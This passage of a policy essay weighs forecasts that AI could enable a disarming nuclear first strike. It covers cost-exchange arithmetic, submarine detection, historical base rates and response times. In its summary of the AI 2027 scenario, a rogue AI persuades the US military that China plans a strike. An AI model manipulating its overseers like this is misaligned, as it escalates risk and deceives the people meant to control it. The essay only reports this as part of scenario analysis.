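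He ties his forecast to a lead over the rival and gives no date. He expects a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence to bring complete dominance, and thinks a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly. Most of his examples require a deployed force, though he suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down an opponent's military before anyone had built that force.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. The war is a poor guide to disarming a nuclear power, because the coalition could lose 31 tanks and still win overwhelmingly, while an attacker who misses one submarine may lose several cities. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. If defenders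 intercepted 99 per cent of all Russia's deployed warheads, about 18 would still get through.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) focused more on what rivals would do before AI could end second-strike security. They expected rivals to carry out preventive sabotage against any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would act because they had lost confidence in their deterrents, before they knew whether the leader could disarm them.

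The most precise dates come from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, American defence officials begin to ask in August 2027 what would happen if AI undermined nuclear deterrence. In one of the two endings, an AI persuades the American armed forces in 2028 that China is preparing new weapons and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. A footnote lists possible American weapons, including perhaps a few thousand undersea drones that could follow enemy submarines and attack them all at once. By 2029 both countries have new interceptors, but also new missiles that are harder to intercept, and they agree to end their arms build-up. In the other ending, the two countries also build up arms, and they reach a deal in July 2028.

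Neither country tries to disarm the other in either ending of the scenario, so its dates are for a loss of confidence and an arms race rather than a disarming strike. Submarine-hunting drones appear only as an idea in a footnote. Even the scenario's rogue AI is cautious in late 2027, partly because people still control nuclear weapons.

According to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI has progressed at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. If everything after April 2025 happened at 75 per cent of that pace, the officials' doubts would move to about May 2028 and the weapons of mid-2028 to about August 2029. Every step is unlikely to slow down equally, however. The group's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation in which superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act to delay it. The 2030 date is for the technology, not for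 the end of any country's deterrent.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, were unsure whether AGI would break deterrence at all. They argued that nuclear weapons are simple machines by modern standards and are not connected to networks a hacker could enter, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable. This is a good argument against the threat from hacking, but it does little to rule out the threat from better sensors, because an attacker can still find and bomb a weapon with no computer in it. On submarines, they argued that physics limits how much engine noise travels through churning water.

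Goldstein and Salib were more confident about how governments would react if their arsenals seemed to be in danger. The United States might let more people order a launch, in case drones killed the president. Other countries might build systems that would fire automatically unless someone cancelled the launch at regular intervals. A weak state might even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating a hidden stockpile where it stood, which no missile defence could prevent. All of these would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely. Goldstein and Salib wanted the question studied in "the coming two to five years", but they did not predict that deterrence would fail within that period.

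Govind Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, has come closest to a dated forecast with a worked-out mechanism. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026), he argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he estimates that a country would need two to five years to build the necessary force after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. A country that gained that lead in 2035 would have the force between 2037 and 2040.

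| Source | Date or condition | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Situational Awareness | About two years' lead on superintelligence, perhaps only months | A capability, mostly through a fielded force |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | When a rival makes a bid for dominance in AI | Loss of confidence, then sabotage |
| *AI 2027* | August 2027 for official doubts, 2028–29 for new weapons | Loss of confidence, then an arms race |
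| Goldstein and Salib | None | Dangerous protective measures if confidence falls |
| Pimpale | Mid-2030s for cheap hardware, two to five years from a sufficient lead to a strike force | A capability, then a fielded force |

### Pimpale's cost argument

Pimpale assumes AI that can do most programming and routine office work, rather than superintelligence. He also assumes the same kind of peacetime surprise attack that Lieber and Press modelled in 2006. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines. Satellites with lasers could detect even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and undersea drones would then track them. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would target any surviving missiles launched in retaliation. Pimpale also draws on Lieber and Press's 2017 point about accurate low-yield warheads, and estimates that a strike using them would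 kill tens of thousands of people.

He thinks cost has prevented all this more than physics has. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's price stays the same, the ratio reverses and the attacker must spend ten times as much.

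The interceptor in this example becomes a hundred times cheaper, but the article forecasts a tenfold cut. That would bring its cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The example also assumes that one interceptor always stops one missile. Pimpale puts the accuracy of current American interceptors at 55 per cent. If each shot succeeds or fails independently, a 99 per cent chance of stopping one warhead requires six interceptors. The table shows the cost of stopping a single $1 million missile.

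| Price of an interceptor | One always works | Six per warhead, one warhead | Six per warhead, three warheads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | $10 million | $60 million | $180 million |
| $1 million | $1 million | $6 million | $18 million |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 | $1.8 million |

If the missile carries three warheads, the defence still costs more than the missile, even after a hundredfold cut. Three points favour Pimpale's argument: a real ICBM costs far more than $1 million, AI would probably improve the interceptors' accuracy, and the attacker has to stop only the missiles that survive the first strike. But most of the 100,000 interceptors could not reach any given launch, because in low orbit they spend most of their time over other parts of the Earth.

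The argument depends on how much of the price of hardware is intellectual labour. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence. Research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching the products the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI eliminated every cost except making and launching, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For total costs to fall by a factor of ten, the cost of making and launching would also have to fall by 68 to 80 per cent, and for a factor of a hundred, by 97 or 98 per cent.

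Pimpale's partial answer is that much of what these companies buy is expensive because its makers must recover research and testing costs from very few sales. A star tracker, the sensor that tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. But making 100,000 interceptors would spread those costs over many more units even without AI, leaving materials, technicians and launches as most of the price. Pimpale says he does not count on progress in robotics. Without it, a threefold to fivefold saving is easier to defend than a tenfold one.

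Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. This is reasonable for Russia, which has no strong AI industry of its own, but doubtful for China, because he puts the current American lead at seven months. If China reached the same level of automation seven months after the United States, it would have cheap production for most of the two to five years the United States would need. His forecast for China therefore depends on the gap growing, which he expects to happen as laboratories guard their secrets better and AI speeds up its own development.

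His date may be too late for the software part. In an April 2026 survey reported by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic staff estimated, on average, that AI made their coding four times faster. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Hardware is slower because someone has to build and test it, and Pimpale accepts that experiments would eventually limit the speed-up, however capable AI became.

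### The case that deterrence will hold

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani accept that AI will make submarines and mobile launchers easier to track, but doubt that it will make a disarming strike reliable. They wrote about AI and deterrence in Foreign Affairs and gave an interview to 80,000 Hours in November 2025.

Much of their case is that submarines are hard to find. Only low-frequency sound carries far underwater, and the sea distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter, and increased shipping is adding background noise. Covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of undersea drones, most of which have little endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances. Russian and Chinese missile submarines mostly stay near home, where their own navies can hunt drones waiting outside the ports. That would be a problem even for the few thousand drones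 in *AI 2027*, which amount to more than a hundred per submarine.

Winter-Levy also cited the defence analyst Tom Stefanick, who has worked through many of the moves and countermoves. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond, which means at least into the mid-2040s, well after the years in Pimpale's scenario. His forecast contradicts those that depend on finding every submarine, but it is also a judgement about technology that nobody has built.

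Countermeasures can be much simpler than the sensors they defeat. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. On land, crews can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive faster, and in a crisis the defending state could attack the satellites tracking its launchers. Many of these measures do not require AI as good as the attacker's. AI may even help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI could make military deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine".

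Missile defence has similar problems. Decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors, and an enemy can falsify its missile tests to mislead any AI trained on them. Winter-Levy mentioned an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's. At a tenth of that cost, the United States could easily afford the system, at about $17.5 billion a year, but it still could not stop Russia's missiles.

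They are least certain about cyber attacks on the systems that carry launch orders. The American network has more than 150 components, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. An attacker could not test its software on the real network without risking discovery, which might look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order them to fire if the country has been destroyed. But a delay could still help an attacker who was striking silos at the same time.

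Lalwani asked listeners whether a president would believe someone who said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Nobody can rehearse a strike on every submarine and launcher at once, so the president would have to trust a system that had never been used in one. This is a strong argument against a deliberate attack in peacetime, but it is weaker in a crisis, when a leader who already expects a nuclear war may prefer a doubtful strike to waiting. The weaker side may still panic, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to encourage arms races and riskier launch policies even if deterrence survives.

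In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the greatest danger is miscalculation during the long period when nobody knows how close AGI is.

### If AI improves very quickly

Lalwani conceded that a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, "could really change the calculus". A rival might then have no time to develop countermeasures. Winter-Levy accepted that slower progress could also leave a rival temporarily vulnerable, as American submarine tracking did in the Cold War, though he doubted that the attacker would be sure of every target.

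IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the arguments about whether China would notice an AI takeoff in time. China would probably see it coming if it lasted months or years, but an unexpected breakthrough could catch it off guard. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* casts more doubt on whether rivals could recognise the threshold of superintelligence before someone crossed it.

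But even if AI advanced quickly, putting satellites in orbit would take longer. Pimpale's two to five years are mostly for building and deploying equipment, and a rival could send its submarines to sea and its trucks out of their garrisons within days. The concession therefore matters most for attacks that need little new hardware, such as a cyber attack combined with existing missiles, on a country whose forces are still at their bases.

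## What the earlier record implies for AI-era dates

The earlier forecasts help in judging the AI-era ones because they give a rough idea of how often such forecasts come true and show how long threatened states took to protect their forces.

| Forecast | Made, and for when | Did the capability arrive? | Main response | Years from decision to deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile gap | 1957–60, for about 1961 | No | Minuteman silos, Polaris submarines | At least 4 (Minuteman) |
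| Window of vulnerability | 1974–83, mostly for the early 1980s | Against silos only, about ten years late | Option to launch under attack, new missiles | About 1 (launch option) |
| Soviet fear for silos | Late 1960s onwards, for the 1980s | Yes, against silos, by 1986–90 | Topol mobile missile | 8 |
| Soviet fear for submarines | 1976–85, for the 1980s | In part, about ten years before the warnings | Longer-range missiles, bastions | Deployed before the warnings |
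| Primacy over Russia | 2006, for that year | Plausible only against forces at their bases | Borei submarine, Yars missile | 18 (Borei and its missile) |
| Primacy over China | 2006, for a decade or more | Plausible until about 2020 | DF-41 missile, silo fields | Over 20 (DF-41), 3 (silo fields) |

For some programmes the earliest known date is the start of construction rather than the decision to build, so the real times were probably longer.

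No new technology took away a previously secure deterrent in any of these cases. Russia came closest to losing one, around 2006, mainly because its own forces had decayed. China had no secure deterrent to lose.

### What a base rate can say

Laplace's rule of succession estimates a chance from a short record. After S successes in T trials, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is (S + 1)/(T + 2). The missile gap, the window of vulnerability, the Soviet fear for submarines and the 2006 argument about Russia make four forecasts. None came true in full, so the rule gives the next one a chance of 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

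That figure changes with what counts as a case and what counts as a success.

| Way of counting | Successes | Cases | Chance for the next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The four forecasts | 0 | 4 | 17% |
| The Cold War as one case, 2006 as another | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| The four forecasts and the American lead of 1961 | 1 | 5 | 29% |
| The same, with primacy over China | 2 | 6 | 38% |

Hardly anyone had forecast the American lead of 1961, so including that case helps estimate how often primacy occurs but not how often forecasts of it are right.

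Davidson identified a deeper problem with the rule when he applied it to the arrival of AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*. The rule gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance of success before any evidence comes in, which is far too high for most ambitious technologies. Davidson instead chooses the starting chance by looking at similar technologies. With the settings he favours, a starting chance of 1/X becomes 1/(X + n) after n failures. Someone who would have given the missile-gap forecast one chance in ten would therefore give the next forecast one in 14, or 7 per cent, after four failures, so the starting guess matters more than the failures do.

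Counting forecasts also ignores time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region with no earthquake in the past ten years. Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the next decade at 33 per cent if each trial is a decade, but at 48 per cent if each trial is a year. The paper's version gives the same answer however time is divided. After T years with S events, the chance of no events in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1).

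Nobody has disarmed a great power with a first strike in the roughly 65 years since 1961. Given that record, the formula puts the chance of one in the next ten years at 13 per cent. For the AI-era dates, it gives about 4 per cent by 2029 and 18 per cent by 2040.

| Period observed | Events | Chance in the next ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 77 years, from the first Soviet nuclear test | 0 | 11% |
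| 65 years | 0 | 13% |
| 65 years, with the American lead of 1961 | 1 | 25% |
| 35 years, from the end of the Soviet Union | 0 | 22% |

The figure in the third row is valid only if the choice of 65 years had nothing to do with the American lead. If the count starts in 1961 because of that lead, Sevilla and Erdil would exclude the first event, and the figure would again be 13 per cent.

The choice of event also matters, because the absence of a disarming strike may mean that nobody could carry one out or that nobody wanted to. In 1961 the United States perhaps could have, but Kennedy did not try. Most AI-era forecasts are about capability, so the 25 per cent figure suits them better than the 13 per cent figure. Roughly 10 to 25 per cent for the next ten years is a reasonable starting point, though Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives estimates that are too high when there are good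 reasons to expect a long wait.

A base rate is only a starting point because it excludes direct evidence by design. In 2021 Davidson's method gave AGI an 8 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent. Five years later Kokotajlo, who follows AI systems closely, expects fully automated coding by about mid-2028. Davidson meant his figure to be updated, and any figure based on the history of nuclear forecasts should be treated the same way.

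### How the record could mislead

There are only six cases, and they are closely related. Four come from one rivalry, and in both American alarms people inferred Soviet weapons from Soviet motives. Because these four failures share a cause, they are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

Secrecy could hide successes, as it hid American trailing of Soviet submarines from most outside experts. If a government had once been able to locate nearly all of a rival's launchers and then lost that ability, the public record would probably look the same.

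Many of the forecasters had something to gain. The armed services that disagreed about Soviet missiles in 1960 were competing for the same budget, and advocates of the window of vulnerability wanted new missiles. Generous, Cook and Pruet argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that current American defence plans cannot cope with AI, and they recommend a larger effort at the national laboratories. All three hold positions at one of those laboratories, Los Alamos. Such interests are a reason to check a forecast's inputs, though they don't make the forecast wrong.

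A warning can prompt the repair that proves it false, and its failure is then little evidence about whether the danger was real. But the predictions of a missile gap and a window of vulnerability failed mainly because the Soviet Union did not have the weapons that Americans credited it with, which no American repair can explain. The best example of a warning that worked is the Soviet fear that missile silos would become vulnerable. It led to the Topol missile, and by the time the silos did become vulnerable, some of the force was on trucks.

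Forecasts can also help to create the danger they describe. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, American analysts almost never recognised that Soviet programmes were partly a reaction to American ones, or that their own estimates could shape the threat by influencing American policy. For example, American fears that Minuteman was vulnerable helped to justify the MX, a missile that made Soviet silos less safe.

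### The CIA's review of its own forecasts

In April 1989 the CIA compared nearly 30 years of official projections of Soviet long-range nuclear forces with what the Soviet Union had built. This review, which appears in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, is the best evidence on whether such forecasts tend to be early or late, because it covers many weapons rather than a few famous warnings.

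The agencies had been worst at predicting how fast new weapons would replace old ones. In 1975 they expected the Soviet Union to replace more than 90 per cent of its missiles and bombers by 1985, but it replaced fewer than 60 per cent. Every National Intelligence Estimate from 1974 to 1986 overestimated the rate of replacement, even in the projections that assumed a low level of Soviet effort. The 1985 estimate projected that virtually the whole ICBM force would be replaced within ten years. By 1989, more than a third of the way through that period, only about 10 per cent of the force was new.

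The review also found that, of 17 weapon systems predicted since 1970, ten entered service later than forecast, six on time and one early. If early and late errors were equally likely and independent, at least ten of the 11 misses would be late less than 1 per cent of the time. The CIA gave three reasons: analysts had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, Moscow had slowed some programmes to comply with arms control limits, and some had run into serious technical trouble. Analysts had also used the rapid build-up of the late 1960s as a guide to later deployment, but the Soviet Union never came close to that pace again.

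This supports later dates for AI-era hardware. But the review also describes a large error in the other direction. After satellites showed how few ICBMs the Soviet Union had in 1961, the agencies cut their projections. By then Soviet engineers had solved the problems with their early missiles, and the agencies failed to foresee the huge build-up that followed. A run of false alarms had made the analysts too relaxed, which could happen again with AI.

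The CIA's review called for comparing each new forecast with all those of the previous ten years, because small annual adjustments can hide a persistent bias. It also called for high and low projections to describe specific political or economic events, and for more attention to sudden breaks. Shortly before the review, in December 1988, a CIA estimate had projected that mobile weapons would make up well over half of deployed Soviet forces by the late 1990s, but such a break came three years later, when the Soviet Union broke up.

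Official forecasters were better at the broader question of whether either side could escape retaliation. A 1981 CIA paper in the same collection wrongly said that Soviet missiles could in theory destroy most of the warheads on American land-based missiles. But at the height of alarm about the window of vulnerability, it also correctly predicted that neither side would be able to prevent devastating retaliation throughout the 1980s.

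### Response times against the new dates

According to the 1981 paper, military forces change slowly because modern weapons take "a decade or more" to develop and test. The CIA therefore thought it could already identify or infer well over 90 per cent of the weapons that would be deployed in 1990. If weapons still take that long to develop, most of the nuclear forces of the mid-2030s already exist or are in production.

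The Soviet Union was often faster than the CIA's rule suggests. In Podvig's list, most Soviet missiles entered service two to five years after development began, although several were improved versions of existing ones. Topol, a new kind of weapon, took eight years. Its successor, the road-mobile Topol-M, took 17 years, from 1989 to 2006, because the Soviet Union collapsed during its development.

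Current American programmes are slow. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that the class should serve until late in the century. Even a modest refurbishment of an existing warhead usually takes about ten years.

Subtracting these times from a forecast date gives the latest year in which a threatened state could begin each response. The table uses 2029, when the new weapons in *AI 2027* would appear at the pace of progress so far, and 2037 and 2040, the earliest and latest years in Pimpale's estimate for a strike force.

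| Response | Time needed | Latest start for 2029 | For 2037 | For 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move existing forces out of their bases | Days | 2029 | 2037 | 2040 |
| Prepare to launch under attack | About 1 year | 2028 | 2036 | 2039 |
| Silo field, to first missiles in service | 3 years | 2026 | 2034 | 2037 |
| New mobile missile, like Topol | 8 years | 2021 | 2029 | 2032 |
| First submarine of a new class, like Columbia | 11 years | 2018 | 2026 | 2029 |
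| New submarine and missile, like Borei | 18 years | 2011 | 2019 | 2022 |

Only changes in how a state operates its existing forces could be made in time for 2029. This is less alarming because nobody in *AI 2027* attempts a disarming strike. By Pimpale's dates, states could complete nearly any change to their forces if governments start soon. A state that waited until its rival had gained the decisive lead in 2035 could have new silos by 2038 but no new mobile missile until 2043, three years after Pimpale's range ends.

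The Soviet Union did well by this measure with Topol, while Russia did badly but had no serious confrontation with the United States during its weak years.

### Would AI break the pattern?

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* presents the argument that progress used to be slow enough for rivals to protect their forces in time, but that a government that automated military research could jump years or even centuries ahead, leaving its rivals no time to respond. If this is right, the response times above are the wrong comparison, because they come from contests between countries that did research at roughly similar speeds.

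Generous and colleagues have evidence for the first step, that AI can make research much faster. They ask what an analyst would have predicted by extending the trends of ten or 15 years ago:

- Predictions of protein structures would have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s.
- Weather simulation would have become 45,000 times faster in about 2045, if it had depended on faster computers alone.
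- Finding the nearly 400,000 new stable materials that AI identified would have taken more than a century.

Forecasters who extended trends in AI-assisted science predicted dates that were decades too late, while those who predicted Soviet weapons usually gave dates that were too early. An AI-era forecast of nuclear primacy combines both kinds of prediction, so neither record is enough to tell whether its date is more likely to be too early or too late.

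All three examples are computational, so nobody had to build a factory, launch a satellite or hide a test from an enemy. The paper predicts the greatest gains on problems where checking an answer is easy, because AI can then quickly try thousands of ideas. It lists new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among these problems. That is plausible for software that a navy can test on recordings it already has, but a new sensor would still need trials at sea against quiet submarines.

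Topol's development gives an idea of how much time faster research might save. Engineers needed six years to reach the first flight test and two more to get the missile into service. If AI had made the first six years of work ten times faster without shortening the last two, the total would have fallen from eight years to 2.6. But those six years included building and testing parts. If AI had made only half of the six years' work ten times faster, the total would have been 5.3 years. Deployment also takes time, as the slow arrival of the last SS-18s showed.

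Of the three reasons the CIA gave for delay, AI might solve the technical problems, but it would not by itself change what a government wants or which treaties it observes. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that armed forces have to test new systems, rewrite their doctrine and rehearse thousands of steps, which usually takes much longer than the breakthrough itself. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the American military has been slow to adopt AI for critical systems partly because it is hard to prove that they work. An attacker planning a disarming strike would need unusually strong proof that its systems work.

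The lagging side can disperse its forces without any advanced research. Pimpale accepts that Russian and Chinese launchers would disperse on alert, but thinks that satellites and AI could still find most of them. Finding most of them would not be enough, because even if the United States destroyed 95 per cent of Russia's 198 mobile launchers, the ten that survived could carry about 28 warheads.

Dispersal is quick to start but hard to sustain, which the table does not show. Even the Soviet Union kept most of its mobile missiles at their bases in peacetime. A rival's lead in AI might last for years, and a government would have to keep its forces on alert throughout or guess correctly when the danger was greatest.

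Generous and colleagues suggest another response for a country that fears a hidden flaw in its deterrent. The United States has developed many kinds of weapons that it chose not to deploy, and the same countermeasures would not work against them. Preparing several of these would make it harder for one discovery to disarm the country, although they concede that doing so could start an arms race.

The lagging side could also try to slow the leader down, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that either China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. This argument is convincing for bombing data centres but applies less to covert sabotage, which Pimpale also lists as an option. He thinks sabotage would work only before the leader had trained the AI systems that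 mattered. He is also sceptical about treaties, because the leader would have little reason to sign one.

AI could advance too quickly for a defender to field new hardware in time, especially if the defender waited to start. The defender is much more likely to have time to order its existing forces out of base. So the case for treating AI as an exception to the earlier record is strongest if one country gains a lead of several years and its rival keeps most of its forces at base.

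### Evidence that would justify a higher estimate

How far an observation should move the estimate depends on how much more likely it would be if a disarming capability were on its way than if it were not. An observation five times as likely should raise an estimate of 13 per cent to about 43 per cent, while one only one and a half times as likely should raise it to 19 per cent.

Another scientific breakthrough by an AI system belongs in the weaker group. Most sceptics already accept that AI will speed up research, and they would expect to see such breakthroughs even if deterrence were safe. These would be stronger evidence:

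- A country repeatedly takes new missiles or satellites from decision to service in a third of the usual time, with testing included.
- The price of interceptors or undersea drones falls about tenfold, and one country starts to deploy them in the thousands.
- The gap between the leading countries in AI grows from Pimpale's seven months to more than the three years that a silo field takes.
- A nuclear power suddenly moves its submarines to new waters or replaces weapons that still have years of service left, which might mean that it has learned something in secret.
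- Patrols lapse and missiles stay in their garrisons, as in Russia before 2006.

The fourth is ambiguous because governments also act on false alarms. If the first three are absent, that is stronger evidence against a new strike force than against a better way of finding targets, which might leave no visible trace.

### Acting on the belief

Governments may respond to the prospect of primacy long before anyone achieves it. Pimpale expects those that lose confidence in their deterrents to build more weapons, allow less time for decisions and rely more on launching on warning. They might also threaten one another's satellites and the industries that make AI chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the worry would spread to every nuclear power, since each would have to assume its forces were at greater risk.

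Horowitz predicts that the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the greater the risks it will take with AI in its nuclear systems. For example, a government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might automate part of its warning system. He also expects people to overrate a new technology at first and underrate it once it has improved. Early on, a threatened state could therefore overrate its rival's AI and then rely too heavily on its own.

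He concedes that there is hardly any evidence yet, and that armed forces have good reasons to be careful, because they want their weapons to work and leaders want to keep control of them. But Cold War governments had the same reasons, and the United States still added launch under attack to its war plan a few weeks before the false alarm of November 1979.

Fear of a rival's primacy may also make countries less careful with AI itself. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) models two countries racing to deploy AGI, which might cause a catastrophe that harms both equally. In the model, the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not make them hesitate, because each country assumes that if it waits, the other will deploy and expose it to the same danger.

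Suppose, using invented numbers, that deployment has a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 500 for each country, and a 40 per cent chance of giving whichever country deploys first a prize of 100. The first to deploy can expect −260 and the other −300, so going first is better by 40. If the loss is 5,000 instead, the figures are −2,960 and −3,000, and going first is still better by 40, because the larger loss falls equally on both countries.

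Tan notes that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon allows for stable cooperation if the two sides can agree before the race begins. His own result depends on the assumption that the loser gets almost nothing because the first country to reach AGI will dominate it militarily as well as economically. A secure nuclear deterrent would weaken that assumption. If the loser in the example kept 80 of the 100 whenever there was no catastrophe, the advantage of going first would fall from 40 to 8.
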